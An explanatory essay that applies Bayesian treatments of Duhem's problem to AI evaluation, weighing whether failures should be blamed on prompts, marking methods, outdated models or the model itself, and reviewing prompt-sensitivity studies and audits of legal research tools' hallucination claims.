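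The formula assumes that h and a together make failure impossible, and that failure is certain under every other combination. Real systems don't fit these assumptions exactly. If an adequate prompt still fails one time in twenty because of the random choice of tokens, the answer only rises from 0.67 to 0.68. The answer changes more if poor prompts often work. If an able model succeeds with a poor prompt half the time, a failure is harder to blame on the prompt, and the firm should end at 0.5. This affects the seller, because the supposedly poor prompt worked on thirty-one of the forty leases.

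### One failure

The table keeps the firm's starting probability of 0.8 that the model has the ability and varies the firm's confidence in the prompt. The calculations assume that the prompt's quality is independent of whether the model has the ability.

| Probability that the prompt was adequate, before the failure | Probability that the model has the ability, after it | Probability that the prompt was adequate, after it |
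|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

Both probabilities fall in every row, so the firm never has to blame only the prompt or only the program. A customer who had good reason to trust the prompt should now doubt the program. If the customer wrote a careless prompt, they have learned almost nothing about the program, and the seller is right to point this out.

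The same arithmetic applies to the hacking test, where the starting probability is usually much lower. Suppose the safety group thinks the model has a 0.1 probability of having the dangerous skill. If the elicitation had a 0.5 chance of being adequate, the model's failure lowers that probability to 0.053. If the chance was 0.9, the probability falls to 0.011. A mediocre test halves the odds of danger, just as it halved the odds in the seller's favor. The group can still report a low probability after such a test, but mostly because its starting estimate was already low.

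### Five failures

Suppose the firm tries the same lease with five prompts, and all five fail. Assume that a model without the ability always fails, and that each prompt had a 0.5 chance of being adequate, independently of the others. The chance that an able model would fail all five times is then 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. The five failures change the odds from 4 to 1 in favor of the model to 8 to 1 against it. The probability of h, that the model has the ability, is 0.5 after two failures, 0.33 after three, and 0.11 after five.

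This result depends on the assumption that each prompt is adequate or inadequate independently of the others. Suppose the seller's hidden instructions limit every summary to 100 words, and that this limit is the only thing that might be wrong with the prompts. Then the five prompts are either all adequate or all inadequate, and an able model that fails with the first is bound to fail with the other four. The probability therefore stays at 0.67 however many times the firm rewrites its request.

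Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a shared flaw makes every prompt inadequate, and that otherwise each prompt has an independent 0.5 chance of being adequate. After five failures, the probability that the model can do the task is 0.34. After a thousand it is 0.29, the same as after a single failure with a prompt that was 90% likely to be adequate. More attempts of the same kind can't lower it further, because a shared flaw would affect all of them. The practice break-ins were fifty different tasks, but the model had the same two-line instruction and the same lack of tools for each, so they count as roughly one failure against the objection that it needed tools.

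Scientists have long wanted evidence from different sources for this reason. Stegenga and Menon discuss Ian Hacking's example of a biologist who sees the same structure through microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles. The biologist can be fairly sure that the structure is in the specimen, because the instruments are unlikely to share a defect that would produce it. The equivalent for prompts is to vary whatever might be wrong, including the writer, the order of the material, the hidden instructions and the scaffold. Five wordings from one employee may all share that employee's habits, and running one prompt five times tests only whether the failure was bad luck in the choice of tokens.

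Hartmann and Bovens (2001) proved that a hypothesis can sometimes gain more support from repeated results from one instrument than from several independent ones. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers, so a long run of agreeing answers is a sign that the instrument is reliable. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that varied evidence is more valuable again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. A bad prompt is usually biased in this way. For example, a 100-word limit will make the model omit the same clause every time, so consistent results from that prompt are no reason to trust it.

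### When it is rational to keep believing

An engineer who has watched the program summarise thousands of similar leases might start at 0.99. If the prompt is as likely to be adequate as not, one failure lowers that only to 0.98. The engineer need not be stubborn to move so little, though it will look that way to the customer. Gershman argues that a strong belief can survive contrary evidence without any wishful thinking, because under the rules of probability more of the blame falls on a weaker assumption. Gershman accepts that wishful thinking also exists, and leaves open how rational people actually are.

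In a 2018 experiment by Gershman, Dorfman and colleagues, people chose repeatedly between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. Some were told that a tycoon occasionally replaced what was in the mine with gold, others that a bandit occasionally replaced it with rocks. They didn't know when this happened. Rocks are weaker evidence of a poor mine when a bandit may have put them there, and people did learn less from rocks in the bandit version than in the tycoon version. They also leaned towards optimism overall. A poor prompt is like the bandit because it spoils results that would have been good and seldom makes a bad model look capable. So it is reasonable to discount failures somewhat more than successes, though people may well discount them more than the probabilities justify.

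The best-known calculation of this sort concerns the moon, which astronomers had found to be gradually speeding up. Laplace seemed to have explained this from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated. In the nineteenth century Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the same observations now counted against Newton's theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. (Tides slow the earth's rotation, which makes the moon appear to speed up.) In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, the philosopher Dorling (1982) revisited his analysis of the case from three years earlier. It gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 before the failure and the assumption about tides 0.6. After the failure, these fell to 0.897 and 0.003.

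Newton's theory escaped mainly because nearly all the rival theories had just as much trouble with the moon. Dorling allowed only 2% of the rivals' share of probability to theories that could explain the speeding-up without help from the tides. He showed that the theory's higher starting probability was a small part of the reason. If the numbers are reversed, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption drops to 0.07.

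The seller has no such protection, because the rival to "the program can summarise this lease" is that it can't, and in that case one would expect an incomplete summary. With Dorling's 0.9 and 0.6, Strevens's formula gives the seller's claim a probability of 0.78, whereas Newton's theory kept 0.897. Dorling drew a similar contrast with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have led people to expect, so Marxists could not save the theory as easily as astronomers saved Newton's.

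### What the excuse costs

In Gershman's calculation, every assumption, ad hoc or not, has a prior probability and makes the evidence more or less likely. "Ad hoc" is just a label for assumptions that had a low prior probability but fit the evidence very well.

In *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, Wilcox (2023) describes the trade-off in making an excuse. Adding an assumption can make the awkward evidence more likely, but the claim and the assumption together are almost always less probable than the claim alone. Suppose the seller explains that the program ignores the schedules at the back of a lease unless the prompt mentions them. That would account for the omission, but if the firm gives this quirk a probability of 0.1, the combination of an able program and the quirk starts at 0.08, compared with 0.8 for an able program alone.

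"The prompt was poor in some way" must be at least as probable as "the prompt was poor because it didn't mention schedules", since the second is one way for the first to be true. In the firm's example, the vague package starts at 0.4, five times as high as the specific one. Judged on this failure alone, the vague excuse does better, although it is the one Popper would have condemned. The specific excuse is more useful on the next run, because the firm can use it to decide what to change and predict what should happen.

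Anyone who blames the prompt is making a prediction about the next run. Suppose a seller's confidence in the model started at 0.8, and the seller gave the customer's prompt only a 0.2 chance of being adequate. After the failure, the seller's confidence in the model is 0.76. If the seller then writes a better prompt and gives it a 0.9 chance of being adequate, the seller must expect it to work with probability 0.69, and if it fails, confidence in the model has to fall to 0.24. The seller can avoid so large a drop only by starting with less confidence in the new prompt. But a seller who gives it the same 0.2 chance as the customer's must expect it to succeed only about 15% of the time, which would be a strange expectation for the seller's own demonstration.

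### Where do the probabilities come from?

All these results depend on numbers that somebody has to supply. Some can be measured, for instance by counting how often a rewritten prompt turns a failure into a success. Others are little better than guesses, and the seller and the customer will guess differently. Dorling dealt with this by varying the guesses and checking which conclusions still held.

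A single bad summary can't settle an argument between a sceptic who starts with a 0.5 probability that the model is reliable and an enthusiast who starts at 0.95. If both give the prompt a 0.5 probability of being sound, one failure lowers the sceptic's probability to 0.33 and the enthusiast's to 0.90. Ten independent failures bring both below 0.02. But if the ten prompts share their one possible flaw, the sceptic is still at 0.33 and the enthusiast at 0.90, and more failures on similar prompts won't change that. It is therefore more useful for the two to agree on a new prompt that differs in some important way than to argue about their starting points.

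A harder problem is that nobody can assign a probability to something they have not thought of. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends the use of probabilities in this field but lists this problem among its unsolved challenges. The standard theory assumes that people have already listed everything they may learn. Testers who had never heard of telling a model to think step by step could not have counted the lack of that instruction as a flaw. They would have overestimated how good their prompts were, and recalculating would not have revealed the error. Leaving some probability for unknown flaws is sensible, but the amount is again a guess.

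Strevens argued instead that Dorling's standard solution begs the question against people who think the blame cannot be divided at all. Dorling's calculation requires the probability of the evidence if the theory is true and if it is false, and a doubter can say that these probabilities are exactly what is in dispute. Strevens's formula isolates one effect of the failure, which is to rule out h and a both being true, but it ignores anything else we might learn from the failure.

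A failure can sometimes count in the model's favor. Dorling mentions the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, but physicists still took it as strong support, because without such currents they would hardly have expected anything like it. (Quantum mechanics later accounted for the factor.) Similarly, a summary might find the termination clause but get the notice period wrong. If an able model with a poor prompt makes this sort of error six times in ten, and a model without the ability makes it one time in ten, the error should raise the firm's probability that the model is able from 0.8 to 0.92. Strevens thought cases outside his formula were probably rare. They may be common with language models, whose outputs contain much more information than a pass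 or a fail, so a tester should read the failures as well as count them.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, thinks the whole approach goes wrong. She calls it "Dorling's homework problem", in which the exercise is to find probabilities that justify whatever verdict scientists reached. If we exchange the roles of the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout, the same calculations justify the opposite verdict. Dorling has a partial answer, since exchanging only the starting probabilities did not save the assumption about tides. One would also have to change how well the rivals explain the evidence, which is less subjective.

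Her example of Sir Oliver Lodge is harder to answer. When the eclipse photographs of 1919 showed starlight bending by more than Newton's theory allowed, Lodge had a personal reason to resist: he believed he could communicate with his dead son through the ether, which he thought Newton's physics required. With beliefs that strong, the calculation would have let him conclude that something other than gravity had bent the light, with no evidence except the bending. Similarly, for the engineer who starts at 0.99, one failure cuts the probability that the prompt was adequate from 0.5 to 0.01, though nobody has looked at the prompt.

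Mayo wants scientists to test the auxiliary separately and severely. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, and Mayo replies that a doctor can test for a throat infection without listing every other possible illness. Physicists can do the same. In the 1920s Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which were supposed to show particles coming from bombarded atoms, but Rutherford's assistants saw none. Gershman recounts that Chadwick settled the matter by showing that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when there could be no particles.

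The eclipse led to excuses of both sorts. Anderson suggested that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. This excuse failed because it required a large fall in temperature that nobody had observed, and the effect would have been far too small anyway. On the other side, one set of photographs from Sobral in Brazil agreed with Newton, and Eddington blamed a mirror that the sun's heat had distorted. His excuse survived because the observers had noted a serious change of focus when they developed the plates, and the calculation was usable only if they knew that change to within 0.03 millimetres, which they did not. Mayo points out that many Newtonians would have objected if they could.

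Her method is easy to apply to prompts. Suppose the seller says the summary failed because the customer put the question before the lease. The firm can take twenty leases that the program summarises completely with the question at the end, move the question to the front, and run them again. If that order spoiled at least a quarter of summaries, the chance of getting twenty complete ones would be at most about 0.3%. So if all twenty were complete, the seller could not blame the order without showing why this lease was different.

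Mayo is right that evidence about the prompt should come from somewhere other than faith in the product. But she goes too far in holding that degrees of belief are irrelevant here, because a test like this seldom makes it certain that a prompt was adequate, and the firm still has to decide how much to trust the program. If separate tests raise the probability that the prompt was adequate from 0.5 to 0.9, the same omission leaves the firm's confidence in the program at 0.29 instead of 0.67.

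## How often is the prompt really at fault?

The property firm's 0.5 probability that its prompt was adequate was a guess. Researchers have measured something related by keeping the model and the task fixed, changing only the prompt's wording, and recording how much the results change. These experiments show which changes of wording matter and by how much, so the firm can judge how plausible the seller's excuse is before anyone reruns the program. They don't measure the share of all failures that bad prompts cause, which would require collecting real complaints and tracing each one to its source.

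### Layout and politeness

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote rules for generating equivalent layouts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:", or the answer options might have Roman numerals instead of letters. For each task they drew ten layouts at random and compared the best with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models and models with extra training in following instructions also showed the effect.

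These numbers weaken the case for blaming the user's prompt, though a seller might welcome them. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so Sclar and colleagues doubted that any layout is good or bad in itself. A customer therefore can't recognise a bad layout by looking at it. If a capital letter lowers accuracy by several points, most people would call that a defect in the product.

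The gap between the best and worst prompts also measures extremes. It can only grow as researchers try more prompts, and few customers will happen to use the worst one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst prompt scored 9%.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested more ordinary variations. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were given 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, each asked 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Politeness made almost no difference to GPT-4o's success rate over the whole set, but it raised the rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Some large differences would appear by chance among 198 questions, but 17 of the 20 that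 the report lists are too large to be explained that way, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

If a seller rewords a failed request and gets a good summary of a lease, the new wording may still not be better in general, because it could produce a bad summary of the next lease.

Only one of the changes, removing an instruction about how to format the answer, mattered much on average. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. The share that each model answered correctly on most attempts hardly changed. The instruction made the models more consistent without noticeably widening the range of questions they could usually answer.

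### Was it the marking?

An experiment that seems to expose a bad prompt may instead have a fault in how it marks answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six tests with twelve versions of the instructions, and marked most of the answers in two ways. In the older way, software compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, or searches the output for an answer in a fixed form. This can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it unexpectedly. In the newer way, a second language model judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one.

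The measured effect of the prompt depended heavily on how answers were marked. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under mechanical marking, depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a language model did the marking. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across instructions, with the average correlation between rankings, where 1 means an identical order, rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Human markers largely agreed with the language model's verdicts.

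Mechanical marking may account for part of the 76 points that Sclar and colleagues reported, since they used it throughout, but Hua and colleagues did not rerun those tasks or models. In Duhem's terms, the false auxiliary hypothesis concerned the marking rather than the prompt.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That fairly describes the averages but not single answers. Their human markers read the answers to 300 questions under all twelve versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, some versions produced a correct answer and others a wrong one. For questions from the PhD-level test that Meincke and colleagues used, the figure was 48%. Randomness in choosing tokens is unlikely to be the cause, because the software always picked the most probable token. The averages were steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses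 on others.

The same research can therefore support both the seller and the firm. A different wording may well have prevented the error in one particular lease, even if ordinary rewording hardly changes the share of leases with errors.

### Newer models and agents

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models with prompt changes that leave the right answer the same. The table shows how many points four of the models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

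| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Untidy typing hurt every model, including the strongest. Paraphrasing the prompt was nearly harmless except to GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may be easier for other models to understand than a hurried customer's writing. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate but hardly less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Its average loss on the most damaging word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

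Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in each model's results into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to wording. Suppose that, of three questions, a model answers one correctly under every wording, one under no wording and one under half the wordings. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the total variance is 0.25, and a third of it comes from the changing answers to the last question. By this measure, wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the two commercial ones.

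Wording can account for a large share of the variance while causing few errors, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little variance in total. These shares are also upper limits, since each prompt ran only once and any randomness in the output counts as an effect of wording.

Randomness seriously affects agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on research tasks and simulated customer service. They repeated each task five times with the same instructions, using the least random setting where the provider allowed it. Agents that could do a task often failed it on some runs. So if a seller's improved prompt succeeds once, the old prompt might also have succeeded on a second try.

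Rabanser and colleagues also compared each agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions with its accuracy on the originals. The loss in accuracy varied widely between models, although most handled deliberately introduced tool errors well. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, and the agents' accuracy rose when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out.

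Sensitivity to wording has probably fallen in newer models, but only slightly and not everywhere. The headline numbers from 2023 and 2026 can't establish a trend because they come from different tasks, prompt changes and marking methods. Rabanser and colleagues tested old and new models with the same procedure and found that the latest were generally somewhat less sensitive to paraphrase. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable change in four models' behavior across 262 reworded prompts. One example asked whether to attend first to a dog in a raincoat or to an unframed watercolour when rain begins. That result covers only one kind of decision and carefully screened rewordings.

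*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) provides contrary evidence from models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording, so greater size alone can't be assumed to fix the problem. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

Blaming the prompt is more reasonable when it leaves out information than when it is merely worded unluckily. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines instructions that have several reasonable readings when the marker accepts only one. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to say what counted as success, more tasks went from unreliable to reliable than from reliable to unreliable for each of GPT-5, Claude and Kimi. "Summarise this lease" is ambiguous in the same way.

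Another common excuse is that the customer should have told the model to think step by step. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of problems. Step-by-step prompting helped a lot in mathematics and logic, but much less elsewhere. The missing instruction is therefore a plausible explanation for a miscalculated rent increase but a weak one for an omitted clause.

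*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineering is the search for whatever wording works in one situation, while prompt science must make falsifiable claims about how wording affects models. A seller who rewrites a prompt until the summary comes out right is only doing prompt engineering.

### Auxiliary oversight

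Never blaming the test is also a mistake. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the tendency to assume that a model that fails a test of some competence always lacks that competence. By competence they mean a system's computational capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, which is close to what a capability claim asserts. People readily accept that a nervous student can fail an exam on familiar material, but Millière and Rathkopf think researchers rarely make the same allowance for language models, partly because researchers are anxious not to treat models as human. They describe three kinds of factor that can hide a competence.

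An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed how such demands arise in tests of grammar. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", or can ask the model which word is likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to answer a question about a sentence. Across six models, the direct measurement generally gave similar or better results. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on such questions is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. The direct check is possible only if the developer lets outsiders see the probabilities, and OpenAI removed that access for one of its models two days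 before the paper's acceptance.

A test-time computational bottleneck is a limit on how much calculation a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation as many times as the user chooses. In one problem, someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. Given the same question, the same model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

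Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Researchers have found it in small models trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A model can develop a general method for such sums and still get unfamiliar ones wrong for a while, because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere with the method.

A task demand counts as auxiliary only if it worsens performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. A tester can check the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether the model improves. People can disagree about the second, for example over whether summarising a lease includes finding a clause in a schedule at the back. A seller could call almost any difficult part of a job auxiliary, so the firm should decide what the job includes before the test.

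Even a genuine auxiliary factor may not excuse a product's failures. Interference, for example, happens inside the model, where customers can't prevent it. It may help a psychologist separate competence from performance, but it is also a reason the property firm's summaries go wrong.

### Nested grammar

Researchers who blame a test often have to defend the excuse in public. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on sentences with nested clauses. In "The dogs that the farmer near the trees owns bark", "owns" has to agree with "farmer" and "bark" with "dogs", despite the nouns in between. People did better than the models on the difficult cases.

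Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no preparation. Blaming the prompt therefore had support independent of the results, because the difference was in the experimental procedure. It also implied that models with similar preparation should do better. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models matched or beat the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

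Blaming the prompt was right as far as the original claim goes, because that claim compared the models with people who had received training. The examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing an ability they already had, but the same could be said of the people's training.

### Letter strings

In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or surpass the average person at several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell suspected that familiarity with the alphabet was helping the models, so in 2024 they tried the puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

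Webb and colleagues blamed counting, which language models of the time did badly. To move two places along a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to work out where each letter stands. Millière and Rathkopf add that people have to keep track of positions too, but can glance back at the scrambled alphabet. To test the explanation, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code, which makes counting easy. It solved the scrambled puzzles about as well as people did.

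This is good evidence for the excuse, though less conclusive than Lampinen's, because a program might do some of the reasoning as well as the counting. Printing each letter's position beside it would better isolate the effect of counting. If Lewis and Mitchell were testing the claim that the model, without tools, solves such puzzles as flexibly as a person, their result still counts against it, whatever caused the errors.

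### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The models did well on the easier puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero as the difficulty rose.

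Within days Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, and offered two excuses. One was that the models had run out of space for their answers. The test required them to write out every move, and a tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for fifteen discs. The other was that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under those rules in a boat that holds three.

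The second excuse, that some of the puzzles were impossible, is correct, and anyone can check it mathematically. Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* using only river puzzles that have solutions, and found that models could solve some with more than 100 pairs. But impossible puzzles don't account for every failure. Apple's team had also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in eleven crossings.

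The excuse that the models lacked room to write out their answers has less support. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, and they wrote it successfully. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to follow the procedure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the excuse more directly by having models solve the tower a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The models still struggled at around eight discs, where the whole solution is only 255 moves, so lack of room was at most part of the explanation.

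The two excuses in Lawsen's short reply turned out very differently, so the success of one was no reason to believe the other. This evidence concerns the models of 2025 and is weak evidence of what later models can do.

### Diagnosing a failure

Social scientists, who increasingly use language models to classify texts or simulate survey answers, face the same problem. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, advise them to consider four possible causes when a model fails. The task may be beyond any language model, in which case the researcher needs another kind of tool. It may be beyond this model but possible for another. The model may be able to do the task but refuse or distort it because of its safety training, which a different model or further training may get around. Or the prompt may be poor, in which case the researcher needs to rewrite it and test it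 carefully.

Argyle and colleagues warn researchers against two mistakes. One is overinterpreting a failure by treating a poor prompt's results as proof that language models can't do something. The other is underinterpreting it by continuing to rewrite prompts for a model unsuited to the task, which may waste months. Sellers have a reason to encourage the second mistake, because the customer does the rewriting. Argyle and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their failures, along with the model, date, means of access, settings and complete prompt, so that others can look for the cause.

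The list is useful mainly because each cause suggests a different next step. For example, if three unrelated models fail on the same prompt, the prompt or the task is more likely to be at fault. The first cause is the hardest to establish, and evidence for it goes out of date the fastest. In April 2025, Argyle and colleagues gave complex reasoning and counting the letter r in "strawberry" as examples of what language models struggle with. Models have since become good at both.

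### Was the model out of date?

A related excuse is that the researchers tested an old or inferior model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often this might apply. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many measures of ability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was growing by about four points a year.

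The size of that gap depends heavily on estimated dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined said when the test took place, so they had to estimate the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways too, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the lag. The typical paper was behind by either figure, but it is unclear by how much.

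Besides using old models, some researchers test the cheaper version of a model when a stronger one is available, and many don't report the settings. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make reporting these details routine.

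They also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they can't say which results a newer model would overturn. A paper that tested an obsolete chatbot may still be right that current ones make the same mistakes in diagnosis. The excuse that a newer model would do better is a prediction, and one can test it by putting the same questions to a newer model, as Scott Alexander did with GPT-3's old failures.

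The age of the model is a serious objection to a paper that concludes that AI can't diagnose a disease, but it doesn't weaken a report that a named chatbot missed the disease in 30 of 100 cases. It also doesn't answer the property firm's complaint unless the seller installs a newer model, because the nine bad summaries came from the program the firm had bought.

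## What happened when vendors' explanations were checked?

Some vendors' excuses are specific enough for outsiders to check. A company may say that the testers used the wrong product, accessed the right one in the wrong way, or asked questions that its customers seldom ask. Like blaming the prompt, each of these replies denies the adequacy assumption and implies that the product would do better on a different test. Since 2024, researchers and journalists have run several such tests on legal research tools and on chatbots that answer voters' questions.

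### Legal research without hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Judges have reprimanded several lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. In late 2023, the two companies that dominate American legal research began selling AI tools that they said would deal with the problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations from its tool, Lexis+ AI. An official of Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content, and an executive later said its method reduced them "to nearly zero".

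The method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The search may still find a case from the wrong state or one that a higher court has since overruled, and the model may present one side's argument as the court's decision.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked the tools 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as points on which courts disagree. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 were based on a mistake about the law. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen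 on solar panels.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, registered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so they could not pick out the ones the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into the product's chat window, as a customer would, and marked the answers by hand. A second marker, who had not seen the first marks, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

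They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support the point. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and properly sourced, even if it addressed only part of the question.

The definition matters because the companies used "hallucination" in other ways. Magesh and colleagues argue that LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

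### The wrong product

The first version of the study covered Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected in a statement printed in full in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*. The company said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to look for cases and statutes, "which is not its intended use", and that the right tool was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The researchers answered that they had asked for that product several times and that the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access.

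The objection had independent support. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of guides, checklists and articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often could not find the relevant case. But the company advertised the collection as a way for attorneys to "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" in every major area of practice. A lawyer who believed this might well have asked the tool the same questions.

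The objection also implied that AI-Assisted Research would do better on the same questions. The researchers ran them on it in the last week of May 2024. They had registered the questions two months earlier, before they had access to the product, so they could not have chosen them to make it fail.

The table gives the results as percentages. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers and shows how many of the rest were hallucinations.

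| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20 | 62 | about 17 | about 45 |
| AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

Thomson Reuters was right that the first product was a poor choice for this work. The second product, which had a larger library, doubled the share of accurate answers and gave far fewer incomplete ones. But the share of answers with hallucinations also doubled, to a third. Complete answers from the two products were wrong about equally often, but the second product gave more of them.

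The legal technology site LawNext relayed one possible reason for Westlaw's high error rate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. The point is fair, because the measure counts one error in a long answer the same as one in a short answer, but it doesn't much help a lawyer, who has to check the whole answer either way. Some of the errors were also elementary. According to one answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

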